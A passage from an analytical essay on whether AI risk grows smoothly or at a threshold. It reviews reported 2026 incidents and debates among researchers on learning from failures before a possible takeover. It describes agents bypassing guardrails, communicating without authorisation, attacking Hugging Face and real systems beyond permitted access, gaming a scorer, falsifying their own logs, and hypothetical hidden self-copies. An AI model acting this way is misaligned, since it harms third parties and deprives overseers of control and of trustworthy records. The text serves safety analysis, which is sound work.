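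*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) analysed 183,420 transcripts of conversations with AI systems that users had posted on X, and found 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026. The paper defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and the related behaviour includes misaligned acts that were not covert. In some cases, coding agents got around guardrails against deleting files, and users lost important work. None of the incidents was catastrophic, but the monthly number rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last, or about 37% a month.

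A rise like this could mean that agents behave worse, that people use them more, or that people post about them more. Posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so if greater interest explains that much of the rise, a factor of about 2.9 remains. Greater use could explain the rest if people gave agents three times as many tasks in March as in October, and each task would then be no riskier than before. Public posts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because few people post a transcript of an agent that did what they asked.

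As the number of incidents grows, the worst one tends to be more severe, even when incidents are no more severe on average. If one incident in 1,000 is serious, a month with 50 incidents has a 5% chance of including a serious one, and a month with 245 has a 22% chance, even if the agents are the same.

Late discovery also distorts trends in incident counts. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents by 16 October. The earliest was from January and the latest from 6 October, but most happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. Counts by disclosure date would surge in the autumn, while counts by occurrence date would peak in May and June and then fall. The fall may not be real, because OpenAI may not have found all the later cases yet. The company has also stopped models from using the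 live internet during training and evaluation, which removes many opportunities for misbehaviour.

Outsiders exposed some cases before OpenAI did. In September, Reuters reported that the company's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, which OpenAI had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). OpenAI replied that it was "past time" to set standards for reporting such incidents (Gizmodo, *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard*). Later that month, OpenAI published six reports, its first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

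The published cases are probably a small share of the total. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites an Axios report that leading AI companies were examining tens of thousands of security incidents. Much of the apparent growth in incidents in 2026 may therefore come from companies looking harder for them.

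### Two months of signs at OpenAI

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents were copies of one internal research model.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to 12 May, when an agent left a note asking others for a missing file during a training run in which OpenAI had not enabled agents to communicate. On 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw both kinds of behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. Staff repaired the affected system and restarted the evaluations. The main attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, 60 days after the first note, and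 OpenAI's security monitoring did not raise an alarm until 19 July.

OpenAI reviewed the records of a training run that contributed to the model and found that, as training went on, agents more often probed the systems around their tasks for ways to cheat and more often communicated without authorisation. Training rewarded some of the cheating, which may have made the model more likely to try similar things later. The small models in the *SimHack* runs described earlier learned to cheat in much the same way.

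Task difficulty also mattered. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that used very high reasoning effort mainly drove the incident, and some tried riskier strategies the longer they worked.

Safeguards made a large difference too. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during this evaluation. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. The same model can therefore seem almost harmless or dangerous depending on the setting. Incident records can't show how severity grows with agency, because they don't let researchers compare models on equally hard tasks with the same effort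 and the same safeguards.

### Known failings in a more severe form

Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The incidents involved four models and seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours.

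Anthropic initially described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the systems they attacked were simulated. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had shown two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was recklessness, in which a model continues the task even though doing so could cause harm.

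Anthropic had seen milder forms of both before. In a business test, for example, Claude Fable 5 called price fixing unethical and then found excuses for it. The company considers the new incidents more severe than any it had reported before, but not a new kind of misalignment. This pattern fits well with the view that risk grows smoothly with agency.

But the earlier cases didn't help Anthropic predict the later ones. Its audits before release didn't show that the problem had become so severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the systems were real. So even if severity grows smoothly, developers may miss the growth if their tests leave out the situations that reveal it.

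Severely harmful behavior did not become more common with every new model. When Anthropic recreated the main features of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Anthropic credits changes in training for the improvement, though it couldn't identify a single root cause. It is also unsure how to interpret the 30% figure, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

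These percentages apply only to situations built to resemble the incident. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further incidents as severe as the original four. Counting those four, the rate is about one incident per 120 million transcripts. This rate is much lower than the percentages mainly because very few of the transcripts gave a model a similar opportunity. A developer who knew only this rate would badly underestimate what Mythos 5 might do given such an opportunity.

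Luck also affects the incident record. An internal Anthropic research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified the systems as real. When researchers reran the model from earlier points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most cases, but a list of incidents would include only the original run, in which it stopped.

Anthropic's findings also differ from OpenAI's on how misbehaviour develops. Anthropic found some biased reasoning during training, but it did not become more common as training continued. Misbehaviour therefore does not always increase steadily during training, even when it is a kind that has worsened in some models.

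### When agents pool their work

The number of agents that worked together in July suggests a change in kind more than any other observation does. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found an unsanctioned message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began.

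The agents divided the work and reached several milestones that Wijk and colleagues think a lone agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. In the older cases of reward hacking, a single agent usually found a shortcut for its own task.

Sharing discoveries can cause a jump in what agents achieve even if no agent becomes more capable. Suppose that each of 1,000 agents has an independent 0.1% chance of making a certain discovery. Once they can communicate and share what they find, each one's chance of being able to use the discovery rises from 0.1% to 63%, which is the chance that at least one of them makes it.

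Yet this cooperation also developed gradually. OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams and believes the unauthorised communication began when agents generalised from that training. The communication had already become more common during a training run before the July evaluations restarted. The cooperation was also incomplete. Agents got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause, some refused to join the attack, and a few tried to stop it. Wijk and colleagues found it hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

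All four of Anthropic's incidents involved a single agent, so severe failures can happen without agents cooperating. But cooperation may not be unique to OpenAI's models, since Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies' agents have improvised message boards.

The agents' motives were narrow for an attack of this scale. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, and they had already worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. They believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the answers, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

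Some agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, though the entries they found were small, obvious tests. In their written reasoning, the agents aimed to fool the scorer, not people, but a human investigator would have read the same records. This was a step towards more serious deception, because none of the cases in METR's catalogue had involved effective tampering with logs.

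These findings have limits. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues used AI agents for much of the analysis, and the agents made errors. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for this work, although the model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Their investigation covered events only up to 13 July.

### Halfway to takeover, or cheating on a test

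Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, Cotra compared the attack with reward hacks from six months earlier and saw large increases in the number of agents, their cooperation, the ambition of their goals and their deceptiveness. Cotra thought another increase of that size could lead agents to try to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company, and expected them to be capable of this within six months, by about the end of February 2027. That group could then recruit newer models and gradually gain control of the company. Cotra was not sure people would get another warning this clear, because such agents might be better at hiding their actions.

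This reading combines the two views. Cotra extrapolates from a trend, as someone with the continuous view would, but the trend leads to a point after which people may no longer be able to correct the systems.

"Halfway" also depends on the scale. Going from one agent to 1,000 covers half the distance to a million if every tenfold increase counts equally, but only 0.1% of it if every extra agent does. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, places recent incidents at Level 2 on a warning scale from 0 to 4, which is the middle level, but nobody knows whether the steps between levels are equally large. Cotra's estimate is best read as an expert's judgement of how fast things are changing.

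Others are less alarmed. Soon after OpenAI disclosed its role, Fortune (2026) reported that experts considered the attack far from the worst misbehaviour that safety researchers fear. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) points out that the OpenAI and Anthropic models were trying to complete their tests, with relaxed safeguards, and had not gone "completely rogue". Experts told Axios that they blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments. Some people who take the risk of takeover seriously also expect more warnings before one happens. OpenAI's later disclosures partly support this expectation, since agents kept misbehaving in ways that people could notice and correct.

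OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" but attributes it largely to familiar problems such as reward hacking, impossible tasks and missing safeguards. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* argues that the company is wrong to treat the problem as mostly ordinary. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told newsletter readers that the attack was a wake-up call because the agents cooperated, which let them act as a swarm and change their goals together. He worries that AI systems may coordinate better and faster than people.

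Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the attack a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing task success in unintended ways. It argues that training agents to succeed at tasks gives them goals at several levels: succeeding at the current task, repeating the kinds of action that worked before, and gaining generally useful abilities. A goal of the last kind could persist after a task ends, so cheating on a single task and having a lasting interest in power may differ only in degree.

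The July agents fall somewhere in between. Some stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and information for the group, and the group's projects continued after individual agents' runs ended. But everything they did in the attack on Hugging Face served the goal of passing one evaluation, and activity fell sharply once many of the runs ended on 12 July. Investigators found no evidence of an aim beyond the evaluation.

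### What an unreached threshold leaves unseen

The continuous view of risk predicted these incidents more clearly, since known failings became more severe and signs of the July attack appeared weeks in advance. But the threshold view also allows for lesser failures below the threshold. Suppose someone considers the two views equally likely, and thinks incidents like these had a 90% chance of occurring by now under the continuous view and a 60% chance under the threshold view. Seeing them should raise that person's confidence in the continuous view only from 50% to 60%.

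None of these incidents shows what an agent does when it has a good chance of permanently escaping human control. An agent that waits for good odds, like the one in the earlier decision model, would not appear in any catalogue of incidents until it attempted a takeover. The agents that do appear took risks for small gains, such as a better score, so they may differ from agents that would wait. Researchers would learn little about patient agents by collecting more of these cases.

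The closest thing to a test of this came between 13 and 19 July, when OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Platformer, argued that the public evidence does not rule out that the agents set up lasting copies of themselves there, though he doubts that they did. If they could have done so and didn't, that would be some evidence that they had no lasting goals, or that they had not thought of making copies. But the independent investigation did not cover those days, and OpenAI has published little about them.

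## Whether safety work can learn from earlier failures

After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic worked out what had gone wrong, changed the training or the safeguards, and tested again, as engineers usually do when a product fails. In iterative safety work like this, developers release or test a system, find and fix the causes of its failures, and repeat the process with the next version. Aviation became safe in much the same way. When investigators trace a crash to a faulty part, airlines can replace that part in every other plane of the same type.

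Learning from earlier failures works only if the failures are recoverable, so that people are still there to notice and correct them. The fixes must also carry over to stronger systems, or developers will have to start again with each generation. Anthropic's fixes after its incidents, for example, carried over only partly to its newer models.

### One decisive test

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that safety work can no longer proceed by trial and error once an AI system is able to kill everyone. In their view, developers have to align AI while systems are still too weak to do this or to stop people from changing their goals, and the alignment has to hold once at least one system could do either if it tried. Developers cannot run the decisive test in advance, and a failure would leave nobody to learn from it.

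*A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, compares this to making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country. His colleagues could first test him as mock dictator of a town. But Bob would know that the townspeople could still beat him up and refuse him the real job, so his good behaviour there would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

Researchers could try to trick a weak AI into believing it could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that falls for the trick is not the AI people need to worry about, and that being told about a weapon is different from having built one. To draw conclusions about a stronger AI, researchers would need a theory of how its mind changes as it develops, and they could not fully test that theory beforehand. Existing systems already make such tests harder. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI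 could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano said in a November lecture that AI systems can notice tests and adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for.

The threshold here is the point at which people could no longer survive a failure, so the argument does not need a sharp left turn. An AI could cross it without any change in its goals or way of thinking, for instance by gaining access to more computers. Yudkowsky also stresses that progress from before the threshold to after it may be perfectly continuous. People would still have to apply lessons from conditions where they can survive a failure to conditions where they can't.

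Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with Newton's laws of motion. They imagine aliens who offer humanity great wealth for making a delivery to another star, and who will destroy Earth if the delivery fails. Scientists who knew only Newton's laws would have a vast record of correct predictions, but they would still fail because the laws break down near the speed of light. Their only warnings would be small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit.

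But the error in Newton's laws grows smoothly with speed. At Earth's orbital speed, an object's true momentum is about one part in 200 million higher than Newton's formula predicts. The difference is 0.5% at 10% of the speed of light, 15% at 50%, and 129% at 90%. This smooth growth would help scientists who could launch test probes at 10% and then 50% of the speed of light, because they would discover the problem before the delivery. Scientists who could test only at everyday speeds would probably miss it.

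### Whether the argument needs a jump

Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine Asterisk, argues in her September 2025 review *More Was Possible* that the book's case depends on a discontinuity that Yudkowsky and Soares never defend. In her view, if progress is continuous, even if fast, people will have "more than one shot" because they can learn from slightly less capable systems. She points out that AI has improved along fairly predictable curves. Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent years there.

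Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that the number of attempts has nothing to do with the speed or smoothness of progress. He compares the situation to an asteroid detected late. Space agencies already know a lot that would help them deflect it, but they would still get only one attempt. Harms agrees that gradual progress would give people useful practice, but he argues that defeating a weak AI that attempts a takeover would not give them experience with an AI strong enough to succeed. He considers current safety work relevant but insufficient.

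Harms adds that nobody knows how closely the first truly dangerous system will resemble earlier ones. An AI that cannot take over has little reason to think about it, so the first one that can might also be the first to put serious effort into scheming. This possibility worries him, but he does not think the argument depends on it.

In the discussion that followed, Clara Collier withdrew her claim that the book relies on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. She still thinks its argument needs "a pretty radical discontinuity", because Yudkowsky and Soares set out to show that present methods must fail, not just that they might. She would accept the weaker claim that the chance of everyone dying is unacceptably high.

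She also argues that an AI's ability to take over depends on the world as well as on the AI. A system could be better than human experts at most things and still be unable to seize control, for example because its plan required biological experiments that take months. People's defences therefore affect where the point of no return lies, and so how long they can keep learning from failures.

Much of the exchange concerned the book's fictional AI, Sable. In the story, a company lets Sable think for sixteen hours overnight, and it works out how to get around its restraints. Collier sees this as a sudden change. One commenter replied that earlier models had similar thoughts, and that Sable is the first one clever enough to act on them. Sable's safeguards fail because it starts to think in concepts they do not detect. The book compares the safeguards to an alarm that responds to thoughts about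 gods throwing lightning bolts but misses thoughts about electricity.

Real safeguards have failed in a similar way. In late 2022, companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, and in 2024 users were still getting around the refusals by asking in Portuguese. The training had not carried over to Portuguese, even though the models understood the language. But people survived this failure and noticed it, so developers could extend the training to other languages. Collier and Harms disagree about whether developers would get the same opportunity with an AI like Sable.

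Part of the dispute comes from treating two claims as one. The first is that alignment has to work on the first critical try, and the second is that people can learn nothing from experiments and failures before then. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes Christiano, who agrees with Yudkowsky on the first claim but not the second. Harms is right that the first claim does not require a jump, and Collier is right that it does not show people will fail.

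The first moon landing also had to succeed on the first attempt. Two months earlier, the crew of Apollo 10 had rehearsed almost everything except the landing, flying to within about 15 km of the surface. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try, but say this happens only when they understand very well what they are doing. NASA understood the physics of its spacecraft far better than anyone understands the inside of a large AI model.

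### Many smaller tests

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked on safety at OpenAI, finds a single decisive test implausible. He argues that AI systems will gain responsibility gradually, rather than going straight from mock dictator to real dictator. Developers will give successive systems the work of an intern, then a junior employee, then a manager, and perhaps later a mayor or governor. Systems with bad intentions would have to hide them perfectly at every stage, while still making mistakes at everything else. If an AI has a 99.9% chance of hiding its intentions in each task that might reveal them, the chance that it never slips in 5,000 such tasks is under 1%.

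Barak therefore expects a series of visible and increasingly larger failures. He accepts that people might explain them away and still end up in a very bad situation, but then they would have wasted many chances, not just one.

He also objects to treating takeover as one event. AI systems will probably become dangerous in cybersecurity and in biology at different times. Within cybersecurity, he expects them to match a top expert first, then a top hacking team, then the most capable governments, with noticeable gaps between stages. He also expects any tendency to act covertly to change gradually between generations, and does not believe an alignment technique would work one day and fail completely after a single overnight run like Sable's. He agrees that AI may eventually be so deeply built into the economy that people might not survive if every system turned malicious at once.

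The incidents of 2026 fit Barak's forecast fairly well, since failures became more severe and people could see them. The incidents also show how people can waste a chance to learn from warning signs, since an OpenAI team had seen early signs of the July attack weeks before it happened.

The calculation about slips assumes that the AI has something to hide. If, as Harms suggests, it doesn't consider a takeover until it could realistically succeed, it has nothing to reveal before then. A slip may also look like an ordinary mistake.

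One commenter, replying to Barak, argued that repairs can make later failures harder to see. A company notices a problem but invests too little in solving it. When the problem starts to hurt the product, the company applies a patch that reduces the problem without removing it, then trains a more capable model. If a model has 100 flaws and the company fixes the 80 that its tests can detect, the model will pass every test with 20 flaws remaining. *Conditional misalignment*, described earlier, found this pattern in experiments. Developers can reduce the problem by never using some of their tests to guide repairs, but those tests still cover only failures that people can survive.

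### The last survivable system and the first unsurvivable one

How much people can learn from earlier failures depends on how closely the last AI system whose failure they could survive resembles the first whose failure they couldn't. One critic of the before-and-after argument noted that a new environment does not always matter, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The reply was that, unlike a change of country, a good chance of winning gives a misaligned AI a reason to rebel that it did not have before.

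How much developers can learn from failed takeover attempts depends heavily on the size of the steps between AI generations. If the odds of a successful takeover rose tenfold with each generation, the chance of success could go from 1% to 9%, 50%, 91% and 99%. Only one generation would fall between 10% and 90%, where an AI might attempt a takeover and people might still stop it. If the odds only doubled each time, six or seven generations would fall in that range. Capability could grow smoothly in both cases, but developers in the first would have only one generation to learn from.

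Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, proposes a way to use an AI's behaviour in safe situations to predict its behaviour in dangerous ones. He calls a situation a "dangerous input" if the AI could really succeed in going rogue there, and a safe input otherwise. Developers would first make sure that the AI follows instructions on safe inputs and is not just pretending to be aligned. They would then study how its behaviour carries over from one kind of safe input to another, until they could predict this reliably enough to trust the AI to follow instructions on dangerous inputs too. The instructions would also have to rule out going rogue.

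Researchers could practise the prediction step many times. For example, they could train a model to follow instructions in office work, predict how it will behave when it manages a factory, and check the prediction. Each correct prediction would make the next more credible. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that this practice can never include the one change that matters, a real opportunity for the AI to take over.

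One successful test would not be enough either. Every system after the first one capable of taking over could also do so if it were misaligned. If 20 such systems are built in sequence, each with an independent 98% chance of being aligned, the chance that all of them are aligned is 67%. So it matters a lot whether aligned AIs can help align or restrain their successors. If they can, the chance of success might improve with each generation instead of staying at 98%. But a misaligned AI with the same job could sabotage the work, as the model in Redwood Research's fictional example did.

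Yudkowsky and Soares reject plans in which several superintelligences keep one another in check, because such a plan would have to work the first time. Other researchers are more hopeful about getting help from AIs. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records an August 2026 debate between Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation. Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence was roughly beyond the reach of current human institutions, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. They then spent much of the debate on scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, often with help from other AIs.

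The time available also matters. One reader of the essay by Bensinger and colleagues thought that three years of work with AIs of nearly human ability would make a takeover look about three times less likely. This is a personal estimate, but it shows how much can depend on the period just before the point of no return. Lawfare lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves open, one of which is what will happen before the first superhuman AI.

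Forecasters were still divided on the question in November 2026. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who disagreed about how relevant the mostly pleasant behaviour of current AIs is to AIs that greatly outnumber and outthink people. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AIs better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%.

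### Continuity in developers' plans

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) lists "approximate continuity" among its background assumptions. This means that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. On this assumption, developers can test their approach repeatedly and catch mistaken assumptions as capabilities improve, and they need to prepare only for the next several increases in scale. The plan leaves new risks from superintelligence for later work.

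Shah and colleagues write that developers must plan for severe harms before seeing them, rather than wait to learn from a disaster. They also describe a second line of defence, which treats the model as an untrusted insider by limiting its access and monitoring it constantly. This helps keep failures recoverable even if training has produced the wrong goals.

The assumption places no limit on how fast progress can be in calendar time. Suppose the next increase in scale takes 12 months and each one after that takes half as long. The first four would then take less than two years, and the fourth only six weeks. If a thorough round of testing and repair takes three months, developers would fall behind at the fourth increase, even though it was no larger than the others. Shah and colleagues recognise this problem and say that AI may have to take over more of the safety work.

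Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agreed with several of DeepMind's other assumptions but called this one "scary as all hell" in *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*. Even if the assumption is correct, it covers only capabilities. In the decision model described earlier, an agent's behaviour changes abruptly even though its chance of a successful takeover rises smoothly. Yudkowsky could accept DeepMind's assumptions about capabilities and still maintain that the decisive test comes only once.

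OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, says the company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can, to arrive at a single discontinuous moment. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It argues that if progress is continuous in this way, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. On this view, releasing models gradually, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, helps safety.

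OpenAI has since changed the wording. The original text, quoted in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, described the caution that follows from a discontinuous view as "disproportionate" to the apparent power of current systems, and gave as an example the company's 2019 decision not to release the language model GPT-2. The current version calls this caution "outsized" and says that OpenAI "initially" did not release the model. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had praised most of the statement but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2. OpenAI had released that model in stages over several months, which is close to what it now recommends. The revised text describes the release more accurately and keeps the commitment to continuity.

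In the statement, OpenAI accepts that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and that some future models may be too risky to release widely. It might test those models in secure settings or offer them only to trusted users. In an earlier statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI also promised to change its plans for continuous deployment significantly if the balance of risks and benefits shifted. Neither statement gives a measurable level of risk at which OpenAI would restrict a release or change its plans.

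Gradual release also can't reveal dangers that arise before release. The attack on Hugging Face, for instance, came mostly from copies of an unreleased model. Learning about such dangers has to begin inside the company, where fewer people are watching.

### Christiano's forecast

Someone can expect gradual progress and still be very worried. In 2018, Christiano predicted that the world economy would double over four years before it first doubled within a single year, so that AI would visibly transform the world before the most powerful systems arrived. In November 2026, he opened a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no more stop them than an ordinary citizen could stop the US military. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano put the risk at "something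 like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

The forecast for the coming year is lower but still serious. Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and that the chance of superintelligence in that time was perhaps one in three if developers did not slow down. These are one expert's judgements rather than a model's output, and Erdil's figures show that other well-informed people expect slower progress.

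AI systems are doing more and more of the research that improves AI, so each advance could come sooner than the last. Christiano's worry does not depend on a break in this trend. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that the dynamics Christiano describes are much the same as those he might have described in 2016, except that they are happening sooner. Christiano doubts that companies and governments are ready to notice when things start to go wrong and respond in time.

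He also expects fixes such as repairing reward hacks and building better graders to help for only the next few generations of models. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Combining approaches could improve the odds. If three each had an independent 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 78%. But they may well fail for the same reason, for example because a capable AI can defeat them all through deception. The hope is that AIs will find a solution during the intelligence explosion, but people would need to be able to trust their work before the problem is solved.

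Noticing a failure is useful only if developers can stop to fix it. Christiano fears that they couldn't, because a rival such as China could steal their models or research secrets and keep going while they paused. He wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms now, until their security is good enough for them to slow down later if their models start to go wrong.

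## Early warning under each view

Developers can slow down in time only if they notice that danger is close, and the signs to look for differ between the two views.

If risk grows smoothly, developers should count failures, grade them by severity and extend the trend. Suppose a company's agents cause 1,000 minor incidents in a year, 100 in which a user loses some work and 10 that damage another company. A forecaster could expect about one incident of the next grade of severity in a similar year, and about ten if the agents do ten times as much work.

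If risk begins at a threshold, incident counts may stay low until shortly before a catastrophe. An agent may behave well because it can't yet plan how to evade its operators, or because it can and is waiting for an opportunity. Developers should therefore test for the abilities that strategic reasoning requires, such as recognising a test, hiding an action and following a long plan, before any one system has them all.

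### Predicting a jump from a smooth measure

In September 2022 the AI researchers Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda argued that people might be able to see a sharp left turn coming. Their evidence came from BIG-Bench, the collection of tests described earlier. On seven of its tasks, scores rose sharply at a certain model size, but the probability that models gave to the correct answer rose smoothly.

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, so a developer can find out how likely a particular answer is without waiting for the model to write it. Suppose the probability of a certain deceptive answer is one in a million in the first generation of a model and grows tenfold with each new generation. A tester who reads 1,000 answers from each model has a 10% chance of seeing the deceptive one in the third generation, 63% in the fourth and almost 100% in the fifth.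 A tester who checks the probability directly can see it growing by the second generation.

Perez and Nanda proposed measuring deception, power-seeking and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) in this way. Developers might then test remedies before a behaviour appeared in a model's output. After readers objected, Perez and Nanda clarified that the method might show whether a behaviour would emerge, but not exactly when.

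Some readers doubted that a smooth rise could show which abilities will emerge, because Perez and Nanda had plotted the smooth curves only for tasks on which scores jumped. Tasks on which scores stayed flat might have similar curves.

A rising probability of a deceptive answer can also be a false alarm, because larger models get better at writing coherent text of every kind. Jason Wei and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers rose together on one set of questions, and separated only in models trained with more than about 10²² calculations. So a developer would need to check whether the deceptive answer was becoming more likely relative to honest ones.

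Choosing which text's probability to measure is also hard. An arithmetic question has one right answer, but an agent could attack a computer in countless ways, so the probability of one particular sequence of commands would reveal little. One reader imagined measuring the probability that a chimpanzee would invent algebra. The result would be almost zero, although humans, a closely related species, did invent it.

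Nanda also expected abrupt changes to be important. His research on small networks suggested that these changes happen when a new internal circuit forms. Researchers may be able to watch such a circuit develop, but only if they know what to look for.

The method works best when success has a simple definition. *Emergent abilities* (2026) gives a formula for this case. If ℓ is a model's average prediction error per token (a short piece of text), its chance of getting L tokens in a row right is

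P = e^(−Lℓ)

A model with an error of 0.4 succeeds on a 20-token answer 0.03% of the time, and one with an error of 0.2 succeeds 2% of the time. If the error halves again, the next model should succeed 14% of the time. If it falls only to 0.15, the next model should succeed 5% of the time, so a small mistake about the trend greatly changes the forecast.

Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, reported seeing no substantial evidence that smooth measures could predict scores on tests that require an exact answer. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the work of Schaeffer and colleagues also doesn't explain which scores will jump or when. The formula in *Emergent abilities* partly fills that gap for short answers, but nobody has an equivalent for an agent's decision to resist its operators.

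### What a clean test record can rule out

A developer that runs 10,000 independent tests and sees no bad outcome can be 95% confident that the true rate of bad outcomes is no higher than about 3 in 10,000. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 100 million uses would still produce about 30,000 bad outcomes.

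Passing n tests without a failure limits a system's failure rate to about 3/n. US aviation regulators require that failures preventing a safe landing happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. To show by testing alone that an AI system fails no more than once in a billion uses, a developer would need about 3 billion tests without a failure, which would take 95 years at one test per second.

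The tests must also be independent. If the developer runs 100 scenarios 100 times each, and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, the runs amount to only 100 independent tests. The limit then rises from 0.03% to 3%.

A more serious problem arises if behaviour depends on the chance of success. The agent in the earlier decision model complies whenever its chance of a successful takeover is below 60%, so it would pass all 10,000 tests if none offered a chance that high. If one real use in a million offered one, 100 million uses would give the agent 100 opportunities, and it would take the first. The calculation gives an upper limit on the failure rate only under conditions like those in the tests.

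### How far below the danger level to set an alarm

Developers can also track an ability that would make a system dangerous, and prepare when that ability passes a warning level. The level should be lower if the ability grows faster or they test it less often.

If an ability doubles every four months and the developer tests it every six months, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between tests. A model just below the warning level at one test could be 2.8 times as capable at the next, so the warning level must be no higher than 35% of the danger level. If safeguards then take another three months to build, the ability grows 4.8-fold over the full nine months, and the warning level must be no higher than 21% of the danger level.

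This margin can become too small if progress speeds up. If the doubling time falls to two months, the ability grows eightfold between tests. A model just below the 35% level would then reach the danger level in three months, halfway to the next test.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds" meant to show that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. If progress accelerates, the company may test more often or move these thresholds. The framework describes them as only "marginally earlier" than the dangerous levels and gives no number. A margin of 10% would be far too small for an ability that grew 2.8-fold between tests.

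The margin also has to allow for tests that underestimate a model. If better tools or instructions would double its score, the warning level should be half as high as it would otherwise be. Such a margin doesn't help if the ability jumps tenfold between tests.

### Thresholds in company policies

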